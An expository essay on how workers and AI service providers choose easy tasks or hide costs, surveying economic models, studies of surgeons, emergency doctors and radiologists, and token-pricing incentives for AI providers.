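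An extra worker can even slow the project down. An earlier draft, *Task allocation in networks* (2023), gives an example with three tasks. One worker can do tasks 1 and 2, another can do tasks 2 and 3, and a third can do only task 3. At ten days per task, the project takes 16.1 days on average when workers choose freely. Adding a fourth worker who can do only task 3 raises the average to 16.5 days. The second worker had no preference between his two tasks and was working on task 2, but he now expects more competition for task 3 and turns to it at once. This delays task 2, and also task 1, because the first worker is the only one who can do task 1 and he does task 2 first.

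These workers postpone the hard task only because they have few rivals for it. They don't find it unpleasant, and they hide nothing. Bloch and colleagues propose a higher reward for the hard task, which in the two-task example would have to be at least 1.6 times the reward for the easy one. No fixed premium works if only one worker can do the hard task, because he loses nothing by waiting to collect it.

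Workers also avoid tasks simply because the workload is heavy. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Efficient Task Allocation*, give the examples of senior hospital staff who avoid night shifts and doctors who avoid rural posts. In their "task allocation games", each worker picks a task, shares its workload with everyone else who picks it, and wants as little work as possible. Gong and colleagues look for rules that get every task done in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome where no worker would gain by being the only one to switch tasks.

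Changing how a task is divided among the workers who choose it is not enough to get every task done. If one task takes 1 hour and another takes 10, neither of two workers will choose the long one, since the short one takes at most an hour. The employer could instead punish workers for crowding onto a task. Suppose five workers face tasks of 1 and 6 hours. The employer opens two places on the short task and three on the long one, ranks the workers, and makes any who exceed those places share 100 hours of pointless work. The three lowest-ranked workers then choose the long task and do 2 hours each, while the other two do half an hour each. The threat deters crowding, so nobody has to do the pointless work. Gong and colleagues concede that the ranking is unfair and that workers resent such threats.

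They prefer to reward whoever takes the neglected task. With tasks of 1 and 10 hours and two workers, each works half an hour if they share the short task, so the reward for doing the long one alone must be worth slightly more than 9.5 hours. In larger groups the employer can spend less by promising smaller rewards to several workers. But the employer has to deliver these rewards, unlike the pointless work.

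### Quotas and linked decisions

Gong and colleagues' rules require the employer to know how heavy each task is. If only the workers know, and the employer has a single unpleasant task and no money to offer, selfish workers will all give whichever answer is least likely to get them the task. Goldlücke and Tröger (2023), in *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks*, note that no rule can then extract any information about private costs, so the employer can't find out who would mind the task least.

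They find a partial solution that works if people care at least slightly about who does the task. Simply asking for volunteers may produce none. Under a two-volunteers rule, a volunteer gets the task only if at least two people come forward. Otherwise, it goes to someone who didn't volunteer. Because staying silent now carries a risk too, some of the people who would mind the task least volunteer, and everyone can expect to do better than under a random draw. The gain is small if people care little about each other.

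When a worker has many tasks, his employer can make him trade extra time on one for time on another. Suppose a housing inspector has ten houses to visit. A hard house takes two days and an easy one takes one, but only he can tell them apart, and he always wants an extra day. If his employer takes his word, he will call all ten hard. If the employer knows that about half of all houses are hard, it can instead give him five two-day slots and five one-day slots and let him assign them. Calling an easy house hard then gains him no time and leaves a hard house with only one day. An extra day saves him more trouble at a hard house, so he labels the houses honestly as far as the quota allows.

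The quota doesn't always match the number of hard houses. If seven of the ten houses are hard, two of them get too little time. If each house is independently hard with a chance of one half, the inspector has to mislabel an average of 1.2 houses in ten, or 12%. With two houses and one two-day slot, the average is 25%, and with a hundred houses it is 4%. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007) proved a general version of this result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. A principal who links enough independent decisions and requires the agents' reports to match the expected frequencies can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome without payments.

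In *Aligned Delegation*, Alexander Frankel (2014) considers a principal who doesn't know how biased the agent is. One inspector may want much more time and another hardly any extra. Frankel shows that quotas and similar rules can give the principal the best worst-case result, because they lead every type of agent to act as if it shared the principal's aims.

This works only if the agent would rather spend the extra time where it is needed. An inspector who prefers second days at houses near the beach will use his five slots on those rather than on the hard ones. The employer also has to know roughly how many tasks are hard. If a wet winter makes nearly every house hard, the errors don't average out, however many houses are on the list.

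### Ruling out some of the choices

An employer can also rule out some options and let the worker choose among the rest. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers (2010) study this in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, where the principal can inspect the project an agent proposes but can't see which other projects the agent could have chosen.

A water company might let an engineer choose one job each month. Relabelling valves is pleasant, always possible, and worth 10 to the company. Half the time there is also a leaking main he could repair, which is worth 30 but means days in a trench. If the company allows both jobs, he relabels valves every month and the company gets 10. If it forbids relabelling, he repairs a leak when there is one and otherwise does nothing, so the company gets 15 a month on average. The ban is better for the company whenever the chance of a leak is above one third.

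Suppose he could also clear a silted drain. This job is worth 10 too, but he likes it even less than repairing a leak. The company should allow it, because he will choose it only when there is no leak, and the average rises to 20. Armstrong and Vickers find the same pattern in their model, where the principal sets a higher standard for projects that the agent likes more. The principal may reject a useful project because the agent would choose it too often, and accept an equally useful one that the agent likes less.

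The ban wastes some of the engineer's time, since in half the months he does nothing when he could have done useful relabelling. The company also has to know which jobs he finds pleasant, because if engineers differ in what they like, a ban that suits one will be wrong for another.

### Trading away from a rotation

A rotation removes the choice. Each new task goes to the worker at the head of a queue, who then moves to the back. Courts distribute criminal cases among judges this way, and some parole boards do the same with hearings. In the long run everyone gets the same number and mix of tasks, so nobody can collect the easy ones. But workers get hard cases equally often regardless of how well they handle them or how much they dread them.

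In *Reforming Rotations*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) ask how much an employer could gain by using these differences without making any worker worse off than under the rotation. Salaries stay fixed, and the employer can estimate how well each worker handles hard and easy cases. It can't observe a worker's type, meaning the number of easy cases that would burden that worker as much as one hard case.

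Suppose each worker's equal share is 10 hard cases and 30 easy ones. The employer could let everyone swap at a common rate of, say, 3.6 easy cases for one hard case. No one would lose, because anyone could keep the original share. But the hard cases would go to the workers who mind them least, even if others would handle them better.

Baron and colleagues therefore give each worker two personal rates for swapping easy and hard cases, one for taking on hard cases and a higher one for giving them up, much as a bureau de change buys and sells a currency at different prices. Suppose that giving a worker called Dana one more hard case helps the employer as much as giving her 3.6 more easy ones. At a rate of 3.6, the employer would gain nothing from a swap in either direction. If Dana may drop only 3 easy cases for each extra hard one, the employer gains the equivalent of 0.6 easy cases per swap.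 If she must take 4.3 easy cases for each hard one she gives up, it gains the equivalent of 0.7.

The table shows Dana's workload, measured in easy cases, if she keeps the equal split or swaps as far as she can in either direction.

| One hard case burdens Dana as much as | 20 hard, 0 easy | 10 hard, 30 easy | 0 hard, 73 easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 easy cases | 56 | 58 | 73 |
| 3.8 easy cases | 76 | 68 | 73 |
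| 4.8 easy cases | 96 | 78 | 73 |

Dana picks the smallest number in her row, so her choice roughly reveals her type. On a graph, the line of bundles she can choose from has a kink at the equal split, where one rate replaces the other.

A wider gap between the rates earns the employer more on each swap but makes Dana less likely to swap. Suppose the employer thinks her type is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2.5 and 5. If *p* is the rate for taking on hard cases, the chance that she accepts is proportional to *p* − 2.5, she takes 30/*p* extra hard cases, and the employer gains 3.6 − *p* on each. The product of these three is largest at *p* = 3. If *p* is instead the rate for giving up hard cases, the employer maximises (5 − *p*)(*p* − 3.6), which gives *p* = 4.3. The same trade-off held down the flat fee for tasks of unknown cost, with easy cases here in place of money. Baron and colleagues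 prove that, if the distribution of types is regular enough, no scheme with more rates can do better in a large workforce. Without that condition, each worker needs at most four rates.

If Dana gets better at hard cases, so that each one she handles is worth 4.9 easy ones, her best rates become 3.5 and 4.95. She can now shed more easy cases for each hard one she takes on. Baron and colleagues conclude that workers who specialise in one kind of case have no reason to do it badly, since small improvements earn them better terms. Before the reform starts, however, everyone handles hard cases under the rotation, and a worker who expects the reform and wants to be rid of them could get a lower exit rate by handling them badly.

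In an actual office, the workers' swaps must balance so that every case has someone to handle it. Baron and colleagues would ask each worker only whether she wants more hard cases, fewer, or no change. The employer then decides how much each worker swaps, at her own rates, to achieve that balance. A worker's answer can't change her rates, so she has no reason to misstate it. If nobody wants a change, the equal split remains. As cases arrive, each goes to the worker who has completed the smallest share of her target for that kind of case.

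### Child-protection cases in Michigan

Baron and colleagues applied the scheme to investigators in Michigan's Child Protective Services, who decide whether to place a child in foster care after a report of maltreatment. The records cover 322,758 investigations between 2008 and 2016, which local offices assigned by rotation to 908 investigators. The investigators placed 3.2% of the children in foster care. Of the children left at home, 16.4% were the subject of another investigation within six months, which Baron and colleagues count as further maltreatment. They class a case as high-risk if a statistical model puts its chance of further maltreatment in the top quarter.

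Nobody can see what would have happened to a fostered child if the child had stayed at home, so the records don't show which placements were unnecessary. The rotation helps because it gives investigators in the same office equally risky cases on average. Suppose one investigator places 2% of children and leaves at home another 9% who are then maltreated, while a second places 3% and leaves 8%. The second investigator's placement rate is one percentage point higher and the rate of missed cases is one point lower, so both must make unnecessary placements at the same rate. Such comparisons are enough to show whether moving cases between investigators would reduce mistakes.

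Baron and colleagues surveyed Michigan's investigators about their preferences, and 322 answered the questions about trading cases. On average, they would exchange one high-risk case for about 3.6 low-risk ones, but their answers varied widely. They rated high-risk cases as much more time-consuming and emotionally taxing, and only slightly more satisfying. In the records, investigators with an above-median share of high-risk cases were 54% more likely to leave at any given time.

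No office has tried the scheme, so its effects are known only from simulations. Baron and colleagues estimated each investigator's performance on half of the cases, drew the investigators' types at random from the survey answers, and calculated the scheme's results on the other half. The table compares these results with those of an equal split of cases within each county.

| Simulation | Unnecessary placements | Missed maltreatment | All placements |
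|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences private | −13.9% | −1.5% | −2.6% |
| Preferences private, five largest counties | −23.1% | −2.3% | −5.4% |
| Preferences known to the employer | −39.2% | −4.3% | −6.6% |

In the first row, the scheme prevents about 1,000 unnecessary placements and 750 missed cases. The last row shows that an employer who knew each investigator's preferences could gain almost three times as much. Larger counties do better because an investigator who wants to swap is more likely to find a match.

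The 14% fall is less certain than the direction of the change. The starting number of unnecessary placements is an estimate, and the simulation assumes that one unnecessary placement is as bad as four missed cases. If types are spread evenly between 1 and 2 instead of following the survey, the fall is 11%. The simulation also assumes that investigators perform just as well when their mix of cases changes, and that the twentieth high-risk case is no more of a burden than the first. Given what investigators said about stress, I expect this last assumption to be wrong for some of them.

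The investigators mostly gain in the simulation. Their average workload, measured in equivalent low-risk cases, falls by 51 from 562, and 26% of them are at least 10% better off. Because cases arrive unpredictably, a few end up worse off, but none by more than 10 equivalent low-risk cases.

Baron and colleagues compare this with a scheme that ignores preferences and treats every case as equally burdensome. In their simulation, that scheme produces better decisions because it can send high-risk cases to the investigators who handle them best. But it makes 27% of investigators worse off by at least a tenth. The heaviest losses fall on those who are good at high-risk cases and dislike them. Investigators in the top quarter for both skill and dislike see their burden rise by 60% on average. The simulation doesn't let anyone resign, so it leaves out the most likely consequence, that the office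 would lose some of its best investigators for high-risk cases.

### Time off as a reward

A rotation determines who gets the next task, but a worker may still decide when to give up the last one. *Clerks* (Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug, 2024) describes how the emergency room at Haemek, an Israeli hospital, sent each patient to whichever ward had a free bed. The administrators suspected that wards were holding on to their easiest tasks by keeping patients who had already recovered, since these patients needed little care and their beds would otherwise go to sicker people. The hospital switched to a fixed order, under which a ward's staff had to care for their next patient even if the only free bed was in another ward. Within two months, the average stay fell from five days to about four. This is a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, but the quick drop is consistent with the administrators'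 suspicion.

Eliaz and colleagues' model has more clerks than service windows, and only the clerk at a window knows when a task is finished. Working is tiring, holding on to a finished task is less tiring, and resting away from the window is not tiring at all. The employer's only way to reward a clerk for releasing a task is to let him rest until his next turn.

Suppose two clerks take turns at one window. Starting a task costs a clerk 2, working costs 10 an hour, and pretending to work costs 8 an hour. If each task takes half an hour, each clerk does one task an hour, at a cost of 2 + 5 = 7. Pretending to still be working on a finished task would cost him 8 an hour, so he releases it at once. If each task takes 15 minutes, he does two an hour at a cost of 4.5 each, or 9 in total, so he prefers to stall.

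Some delay is then unavoidable, but it is partly self-correcting because each clerk's stalling gives the other a longer rest. If we ignore discounting, the clerks in this example must stall for nearly four minutes per task on average, which cuts output from 4 tasks an hour to 3.2. Two clerks never complete more than 4 an hour, however fast they become. Three clerks who need 12 minutes per task get enough rest to release their work immediately, and they complete 5. Eliaz and colleagues also conclude that a slightly larger group of mediocre workers can outperform a smaller group of very fast ones.

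The rest must also be long enough to prevent other tricks. If clerks can stall before finishing a task, the self-correcting delays no longer work and the employer has to intervene. If they can pass off unfinished work as finished, it helps to give any task that comes back, along with all later tasks, to the clerk who released it. In the version with two clerks and one window, this stops the practice completely if unfinished work comes back often enough.

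When the employer can see results, it can make workers' time off depend on them. Ji and Vong (2025), in *Task assignment as dynamic incentives*, study a disliked task that one worker at a time must do, where effort makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Under their rule, a worker keeps the task until he produces a good result, then rests until each of the others has produced one. If a worker succeeds 80% of the time when he tries and 40% when he shirks, he keeps the task for an average of 1.25 rounds if he tries and 2.5 if he shirks. Ji and Vong prove that if any assignment rule can get every worker to make an effort, this one can.

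The rule treats identical workers unequally, because at any moment the worker who has just succeeded can expect a lighter load than the one whose turn is next. Ji and Vong show that every rule that secures full effort creates some inequality of this kind. Hiring more workers or measuring results more accurately strengthens the incentive to work and narrows the gap. Making the time off more pleasant also strengthens the incentive but widens the gap between those who are resting and those who are not.

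## Do human workers pick the cheap tasks, and what does it cost?

Much of the field evidence on task choice comes from medicine, because medical records show who treated each patient, when, and what happened afterwards, though not why a doctor chose one patient over another. A doctor who leaves a hard case waiting may be saving effort or protecting a published score, as the agents in the models would. But the doctor may instead mistakenly believe that finishing several small jobs is the quickest way through the day, or know that a colleague would handle the case better.

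As with the psychiatric hospitals in New Hampshire, a lower average time or cost per patient may also reflect easier cases rather than a change in effort. To tell which, researchers need to know how hard each doctor's cases were and, ideally, which other cases the doctor could have taken.

### Heart surgeons with published death rates

New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Nobody's pay depended directly on these "report cards", but a bad one could ruin a surgeon's reputation. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) asked whether the report cards led surgeons and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

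Dranove and colleagues used records from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, covering about 970,000 bypass operations and 1.77 million heart attacks from 1987 to 1994. They measured how sick patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, and compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. The heart attack patients served as a check, because surgeons can usually decline to do a bypass but can't choose who arrives with a heart attack.

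Between 1990 and 1994, hospital spending on bypass patients in the year before their surgery fell by 7% in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients, prior-year spending rose by 8 to 9% in both groups of states. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and for national trends, Dranove and colleagues estimate that, because of the report cards, the patients who got bypass surgery were about 4 to 5% less sick on average.

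The surgeons operated more, so they weren't slacking. A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1%. The extra operations all went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before, which is close to what Ellis calls creaming. Among sicker patients, the bypass rate barely moved in the main estimates, but it fell by about one point when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Sicker patients' rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside, also fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, from 8.8%, although the report cards didn't cover that procedure.

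These patients then did worse. Relative to the change for healthier patients, their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 9.4% for all heart attack patients. Repeat heart attacks rose by 0.5 points, against an average of 5.5%. Deaths among sicker patients also rose by 0.8 points in one of the two main estimates, but showed no clear change in the other. Hospital spending per heart attack patient rose by about 4%, though the increase is less certain when the comparison is with neighbouring states.

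Taken alone, the published figures suggest the opposite, because deaths among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had concluded that the report cards improved surgery. Dranove and colleagues find a similar fall when they look only at people who had the operation, but they attribute it to the healthier mix of patients.

They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Their own data don't show a surgeon turning anyone away.

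Some of those patients ended up with a better surgeon. Outside teaching hospitals, bypass patients were about 17% less sick than before, while those at teaching hospitals were about as sick as before. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals were sicker than before. If teaching hospitals are better at hard cases, as Dranove and colleagues assume, this sorting is useful, as when two translators each take the document they find easier. But the sorting didn't make up for the delays and the treatments that sick patients no longer received.

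The estimates cover at most the first four years of report cards, and only two states had them in this form. If heart care in those states changed in some other way at the same time, that could explain part of the result, although the main findings on bypasses and complications remained after a check for trends that had begun earlier. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might improve, so the long-term effect could be better than the early one.

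### Correcting scores for difficult patients

Both states used risk adjustment to try to protect surgeons who took hard cases. Risk adjustment compares the number of a surgeon's patients who died with the number expected to die if an average surgeon had treated similar patients.

Suppose the state's database records only whether a patient has diabetes. On average, 2% of patients without diabetes die after a bypass and 6% of those with it. A surgeon who operates on 100 of each should expect 2 + 6 = 8 deaths. One who operates on 200 patients without diabetes should expect 4. If both surgeons are average, the first has twice as many deaths, but each has as many as expected, so the second gains nothing by avoiding patients with diabetes.

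Now suppose that half of diabetics have a mild form and a 3% risk of death, while the other half have a severe form and a 9% risk. The surgeon can tell which form a patient has by examining them, but the database doesn't record it. The table shows what happens to equally skilled surgeons who each treat 100 patients without diabetes and 100 with it.

| Diabetics the surgeon accepts | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Difference |
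|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mild, 50 severe | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 mild | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 100 severe | 11 | 8 | +3 |

The surgeon who refuses severe cases now seems to save three lives, while the one who takes them seems to lose three. Mild diabetics have become more attractive to surgeons than patients without diabetes, because each adds 0.06 to expected deaths but only 0.03 to actual deaths. Recording the severity of diabetes in the database would fix this example, but surgeons would still notice things it leaves out, such as how frail a patient looks. Dranove and colleagues expect doctors to have information that even the most detailed database lacks.

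They give two further reasons why surgeons might avoid the sick, which hold even if the state sees everything the surgeon sees. One is that a weak surgeon is easier to detect from results on hard cases. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1 in 100 healthy patients and 5 in 100 sick ones, while a weaker surgeon loses 1.5 in 100 healthy patients and 10 in 100 sick ones. Per hundred operations, the gap is 5 deaths among the sick but only half a death among the healthy, which nobody could distinguish from luck. The weaker surgeon therefore has a reason to refuse sick patients, and those patients may be better off if the good surgeon has room for them.

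The other reason is risk aversion. An average surgeon who operates on 100 patients with a 2% risk of death expects 2 deaths, and luck typically moves the total by about 1.4. With a 10% risk, the surgeon expects 10 deaths, and luck typically moves the total by 3. If the score is actual minus expected deaths, it therefore varies more with sicker patients, and a surgeon may fear bad luck more than he values good luck. But if the state divides actual deaths by expected deaths, luck affects the scores of surgeons with low-risk patients more.

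Risk adjustment also lets a hospital improve its score without turning anyone away. In the example, a hospital that falsely lists ten patients as diabetic raises its expected deaths by 0.4. Ederer and colleagues cite a study of Britain's National Health Service by Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma as evidence that organisations exploit classification rules in this way. They also cite research on salespeople, software vendors and airlines showing that people time their work to collect temporarily high rewards. A better score may therefore reflect better work, easier cases, different record-keeping or different timing.

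### Easy patients in a busy emergency department

Doctors may also pick easier cases simply because they are busy. In *Task Selection and Workload* (2017), KC, Staats and colleagues studied the emergency department of a large hospital on the American East Coast. A nurse assessed each arriving patient and added them to an on-screen list, from which the doctors chose whom to treat next. KC and colleagues used the times in two years of records, covering more than 90,000 visits, to reconstruct who was waiting and how many patients each doctor already had. They counted the 18% of patients with less serious conditions as easy.

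The odds that a doctor's next pick would be an easy patient rose by 18% for each patient already in the doctor's care. If a doctor with an average load picks an easy patient 18% of the time, one more patient raises that to about 21%. The average load was 4.3 patients, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so a doctor one standard deviation busier than average would pick an easy patient about 25% of the time. Patients arrive more or less at random, so busy doctors are unlikely to have simply had easier patients to choose from.

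KC and colleagues estimate that an easy patient takes about half as long as a hard one when the doctor has four patients. Picking easy patients first therefore gets more people out of the department in the next few hours, and can be sensible. If one patient needs an hour and another needs three, they leave after 1 and 4 hours when the shorter case goes first, an average of 2.5 hours. In the other order they leave after 3 and 4 hours, an average of 3.5. But treating easy patients first does harm if the sicker patient gets worse while waiting, or if new easy patients keep arriving and the hard one is never treated.

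To test whether picking easy patients hurts performance in the long run, KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strongly each turned to easy patients when busy. After adjusting for case difficulty, the half with the stronger tendency took 5.6% longer per patient. They also earned the hospital about 0.29 fewer billing units per patient, against an average of 5.15. But this compares different doctors over the same two years and doesn't track how a doctor changes after picking easy cases. The slowness may come first, if slow doctors fall behind and then pick easy patients to catch up.

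*Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on this point, using six years of data. Doctors who picked easy patients appeared to treat more people per shift, but they got through less work after adjusting for its complexity. Doctors also learned less about treating patients quickly from easy cases than from hard ones. A hospital that counts patients per shift would therefore reward doctors for picking easy patients without noticing that they learn less.

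KC and colleagues ran a lab experiment to find out why people do this. In the 2017 version, 232 participants typed out a page of text, and half of them also had to count certain words in a song. They then chose between two versions of a new task, one described as difficult and the other as easy. Of those who had to count words, 14% chose the difficult version, compared with 39% of the others.

The explanation is less settled than the result. The 2017 draft attributed the choice to the good feeling of finishing a task and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause. The 2020 version attributed it to fatigue and a sense of progress. In the 2017 experiment, the busier participants felt less good about their work and thought they had made less progress, so it seems unlikely that they chose easy tasks for the pleasure of finishing them. They may just have been tired, and a hard patient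 really does take more effort for a tired doctor.

The data from this experiment also call for caution. On the Many Co-Authors page about who handled the data for *Task Selection And Workload*, Francesca Gino's three co-authors all say that she was involved in collecting the laboratory data and that they never had the raw files. One of them, Bradley Staats, adds that Gino had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data. The finding that busy doctors pick easier patients is therefore more reliable than any account of their motives.

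### Radiologists who rearrange their own work

An emergency doctor who skips a hard patient may leave that patient to a colleague, whereas a radiologist who skips a hard scan in a personal queue mostly leaves it for later. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who received cases at random and could read them out of order. The radiologists tended to bring forward cases they expected to finish quickly and cases similar to each other, and they did this more as they gained experience.

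Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* reports that reading cases out of order increased radiologists' reading times by 13%. If they had kept to the assigned order, their practice would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profits by 3%. According to estimates in Ibanez and colleagues' online appendix, radiologists who picked the shortest case took 5 to 6% longer to read it than when they picked another case out of order, even after allowing for the type of case and the number of images.

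The likely reason is that choosing takes time. The radiologists worked faster when similar cases happened to follow each other, but they lost more time than they gained when they grouped similar cases themselves. Experienced radiologists lost less time from each change of order.

This looks more like a mistake than gaming. Postponing a hard scan doesn't lighten the radiologist's workload, and searching for another case takes some of his own time. Some radiologists may have had good reasons to move a case forward, such as a worried colleague waiting for the result, and a study of working speed would measure the delay but not the benefit.

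Ibanez and colleagues also checked whether radiologists who had often changed the order in the past were slower now, and found no effect. This differs from the emergency department, where doctors learned less from easy cases. The difference may be because a radiologist eventually reads the hard scans in the queue and learns from them, while an emergency doctor who leaves hard patients to others doesn't get that practice.

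### Choosing scans by what they pay

Other radiologists work from home and choose scans from a shared pool. Bernardo Quiroga of West Virginia University and his co-authors analysed one such platform, which thousands of American hospitals use. They found that these systems contribute to delays in care, Imaging Technology News (2023) reports. A patient waiting for a scan result before going home occupies a bed that someone else needs.

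Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study in which low-priority scans came back significantly sooner if they paid well for the work involved. Reading took up only a small part of the turnaround time, so the researchers concluded that radiologists were picking up the well-paying scans earlier. About two thirds of the scans were "stat", meaning they were for acute but not life-threatening conditions and should have been read before low-priority ones.

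These radiologists behave much like the agent in the flat-fee example. If a simple scan pays 40 for ten minutes' work and a complex one pays 60 for twenty, a radiologist earns 4 a minute from the first and 3 from the second, and has a reason to take the simple one even if the other patient is sicker. But the researchers could estimate each scan's pay and workload, so the platform presumably could too. It could raise the fee for the complex scan to 80 so that both pay 4 a minute, much as garages pay mechanics by standard hours. Private knowledge would then matter only for the remaining differences, such as a scan that one radiologist finds unusually hard.

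### What holds the effect back

Many of these effects are modest. One extra patient in a doctor's care changes the share of easy picks by about three percentage points, and the average bypass patient became about 5% less sick even when surgeons' names appeared beside their death rates. The effect of an extra patient also varies widely between doctors. In the 2017 emergency-department data, the baseline effect was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between doctors.

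The most direct way to limit workers' choice of tasks is to have someone else assign them. Heart attack patients arrive by ambulance or emergency admission, so hospitals don't choose them. Radiologists with personal queues couldn't choose which cases entered them, and Michigan's child-protection investigators get their cases by rotation. But assignment protects only partly against selection. Sicker heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania reached a hospital but were then less likely to get an angioplasty.

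A change in what the score covers can have a similar effect. A surgeon's bypass score includes only the patients he operates on, so he can keep a risky patient out of it by not operating. If the score covered everyone who arrived with a heart attack, as Dranove and colleagues suggest, refusing to operate would not remove the patient from it. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths grouped by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence there that hospitals had changed which patients got a bypass. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points. However, these states used cruder data than New York and Pennsylvania, and a similar national report card was already in use, so their reports may have had little influence.

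Professional norms probably matter too, although none of these studies measures them. In the diabetes example, a surgeon who cared only about the score would refuse every severe diabetic. If real surgeons had done that, their patients would probably have become much less sick than they did. Some surgeons may have felt obliged to treat people who needed them. But hospitals also need the income, and a surgeon can't always tell which patients are riskier than the database suggests. In the emergency department, it is harder to pass over a patient a nurse has just marked as urgent. The Kenan Institute's *Institute Insights* describes the doctors there as choosing among non-urgent patients in a full waiting room, which would mean they had little discretion over the worst cases.

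Concern for reputation can lead surgeons either to avoid hard cases or to accept them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) argues that report cards affect the selection of patients only when the public can see them. The post concedes that the evidence is hard to interpret, because patients who see a report card also change which hospital they choose. If the post is right, surgeons avoided sick patients to protect their reputations. But the cardiologists in the survey noticed when surgeons became reluctant, and they decide where to send the next patient. A surgeon known for refusing hard cases could therefore lose easy ones too, if cardiologists can send them elsewhere. A radiologist working from home who skips a difficult scan risks much less, because the scan stays in the pool and any of the other radiologists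 could have taken it.

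## When a company sells AI work, which costs are hidden from the buyer?

When a company sells the work of an AI model, the company is the agent and the customer is the principal. The company pays for the computing power behind each answer, so it saves money by using less, much as a radiologist saves effort by skipping a difficult scan. The cost of an answer depends on the size of the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it processes, and whether a person checks the result.

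The customer usually sees only the answer and the bill, not which model ran or how long it reasoned. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider operates the computers, so it can quietly answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most major providers charge for reasoning tokens but show customers at most a summary of them. The choice of model and the length of the reasoning are both hidden actions. The customer may also not know how hard a task is for the model. If the provider can tell before deciding whether to take the task, this difficulty is hidden information.

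### Three ways to charge for the same work

Suppose a retailer hires a provider to answer shoppers' enquiries. Of every 100 enquiries, 70 are easy, such as where a parcel is, and 30 are hard, such as a disputed refund. An easy answer takes 1,000 tokens and a hard one takes 3,000. The provider has promised to use its large model, which costs 10 cents per 1,000 tokens to run, but it also has a small model that costs 2 cents per 1,000. The retailer's own staff handle anything the provider doesn't resolve.

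| | Easy enquiry | Hard enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the large model resolves it | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that the small model resolves it | 90% | 10% |
| Staff time saved if resolved | $1 | $2 |

The retailer could pay 15 cents per 1,000 tokens, a flat fee of 25 cents per enquiry, or 40 cents per resolved enquiry. The next table shows the provider's average profit per enquiry in cents, assuming that longer answers don't resolve more enquiries than shorter ones.

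| What the provider does | Per token: easy | Per token: hard | Flat fee: easy | Flat fee: hard | Per success: easy | Per success: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, normal length | 5 | 15 | 15 | −5 | 28 | −6 |
| Large model, twice the length | 10 | 30 | 5 | −35 | 18 | −36 |
| Small model, normal length | 13 | 39 | 23 | 19 | 34 | −2 |
| Passes the enquiry to staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

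When buyers pay per token, providers have an incentive to pad their answers, since an answer twice as long earns twice the profit. They also have an incentive to run a smaller, cheaper model and bill at the larger one's price.

Under the flat fee, padding only costs the provider money, but the small model is still more profitable for both kinds of enquiry. The retailer then pays 25 cents per hard enquiry for a one in ten chance of saving $2, which is worth 20 cents. If the retailer could ensure that the large model ran, the provider would lose 5 cents on each hard enquiry and would refuse them if it could.

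When the provider is paid a fee per success, it uses the small model for easy enquiries. This is efficient because it saves 8 cents of computing and gives up only 5 cents' worth of resolved enquiries. But the provider would lose money on hard enquiries with either model, so it passes them all to the retailer's staff. The large model would have saved an average of $1.20 of staff time on each hard enquiry, at a cost of 30 cents.

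A fee just over 50 cents would make it worthwhile for the provider to use the large model on hard enquiries. The retailer's gain per hundred enquiries would rise from about $38 to about $58, even though it would pay more for the easy ones too. But the retailer can't work out the right fee because it doesn't know the provider's costs, and the provider would gain by claiming that the figure is 80 cents. Charging the provider 5 cents for each enquiry it passes on wouldn't help either. In Ellis's terms, the provider would switch from dumping to skimping. It would answer the hard enquiries with the small model, because losing 2 cents is better than losing 5 or 6.

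*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports that several prominent AI providers are promoting pricing based on outcomes. How far such a provider can pick easy cases depends on its contract, especially who decides that a case is resolved and whether the provider can hand cases over freely. None of the studies discussed here measures whether providers paid per success leave the hard cases to others, so that part of the example is still a prediction for AI services.

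### Overcharging and padding

A provider that charges by the token can overcharge without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into more or fewer tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider reports four, so the customer sees the same word but pays twice as much for it.

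Price competition can make the overreporting of tokens worse. Suppose an honest provider charges 10 cents per 1,000 tokens. A rival can advertise 8 cents, report 1,250 tokens for every 1,000 that the model generates, and send the same bill. Customers who compare advertised prices will choose the rival.

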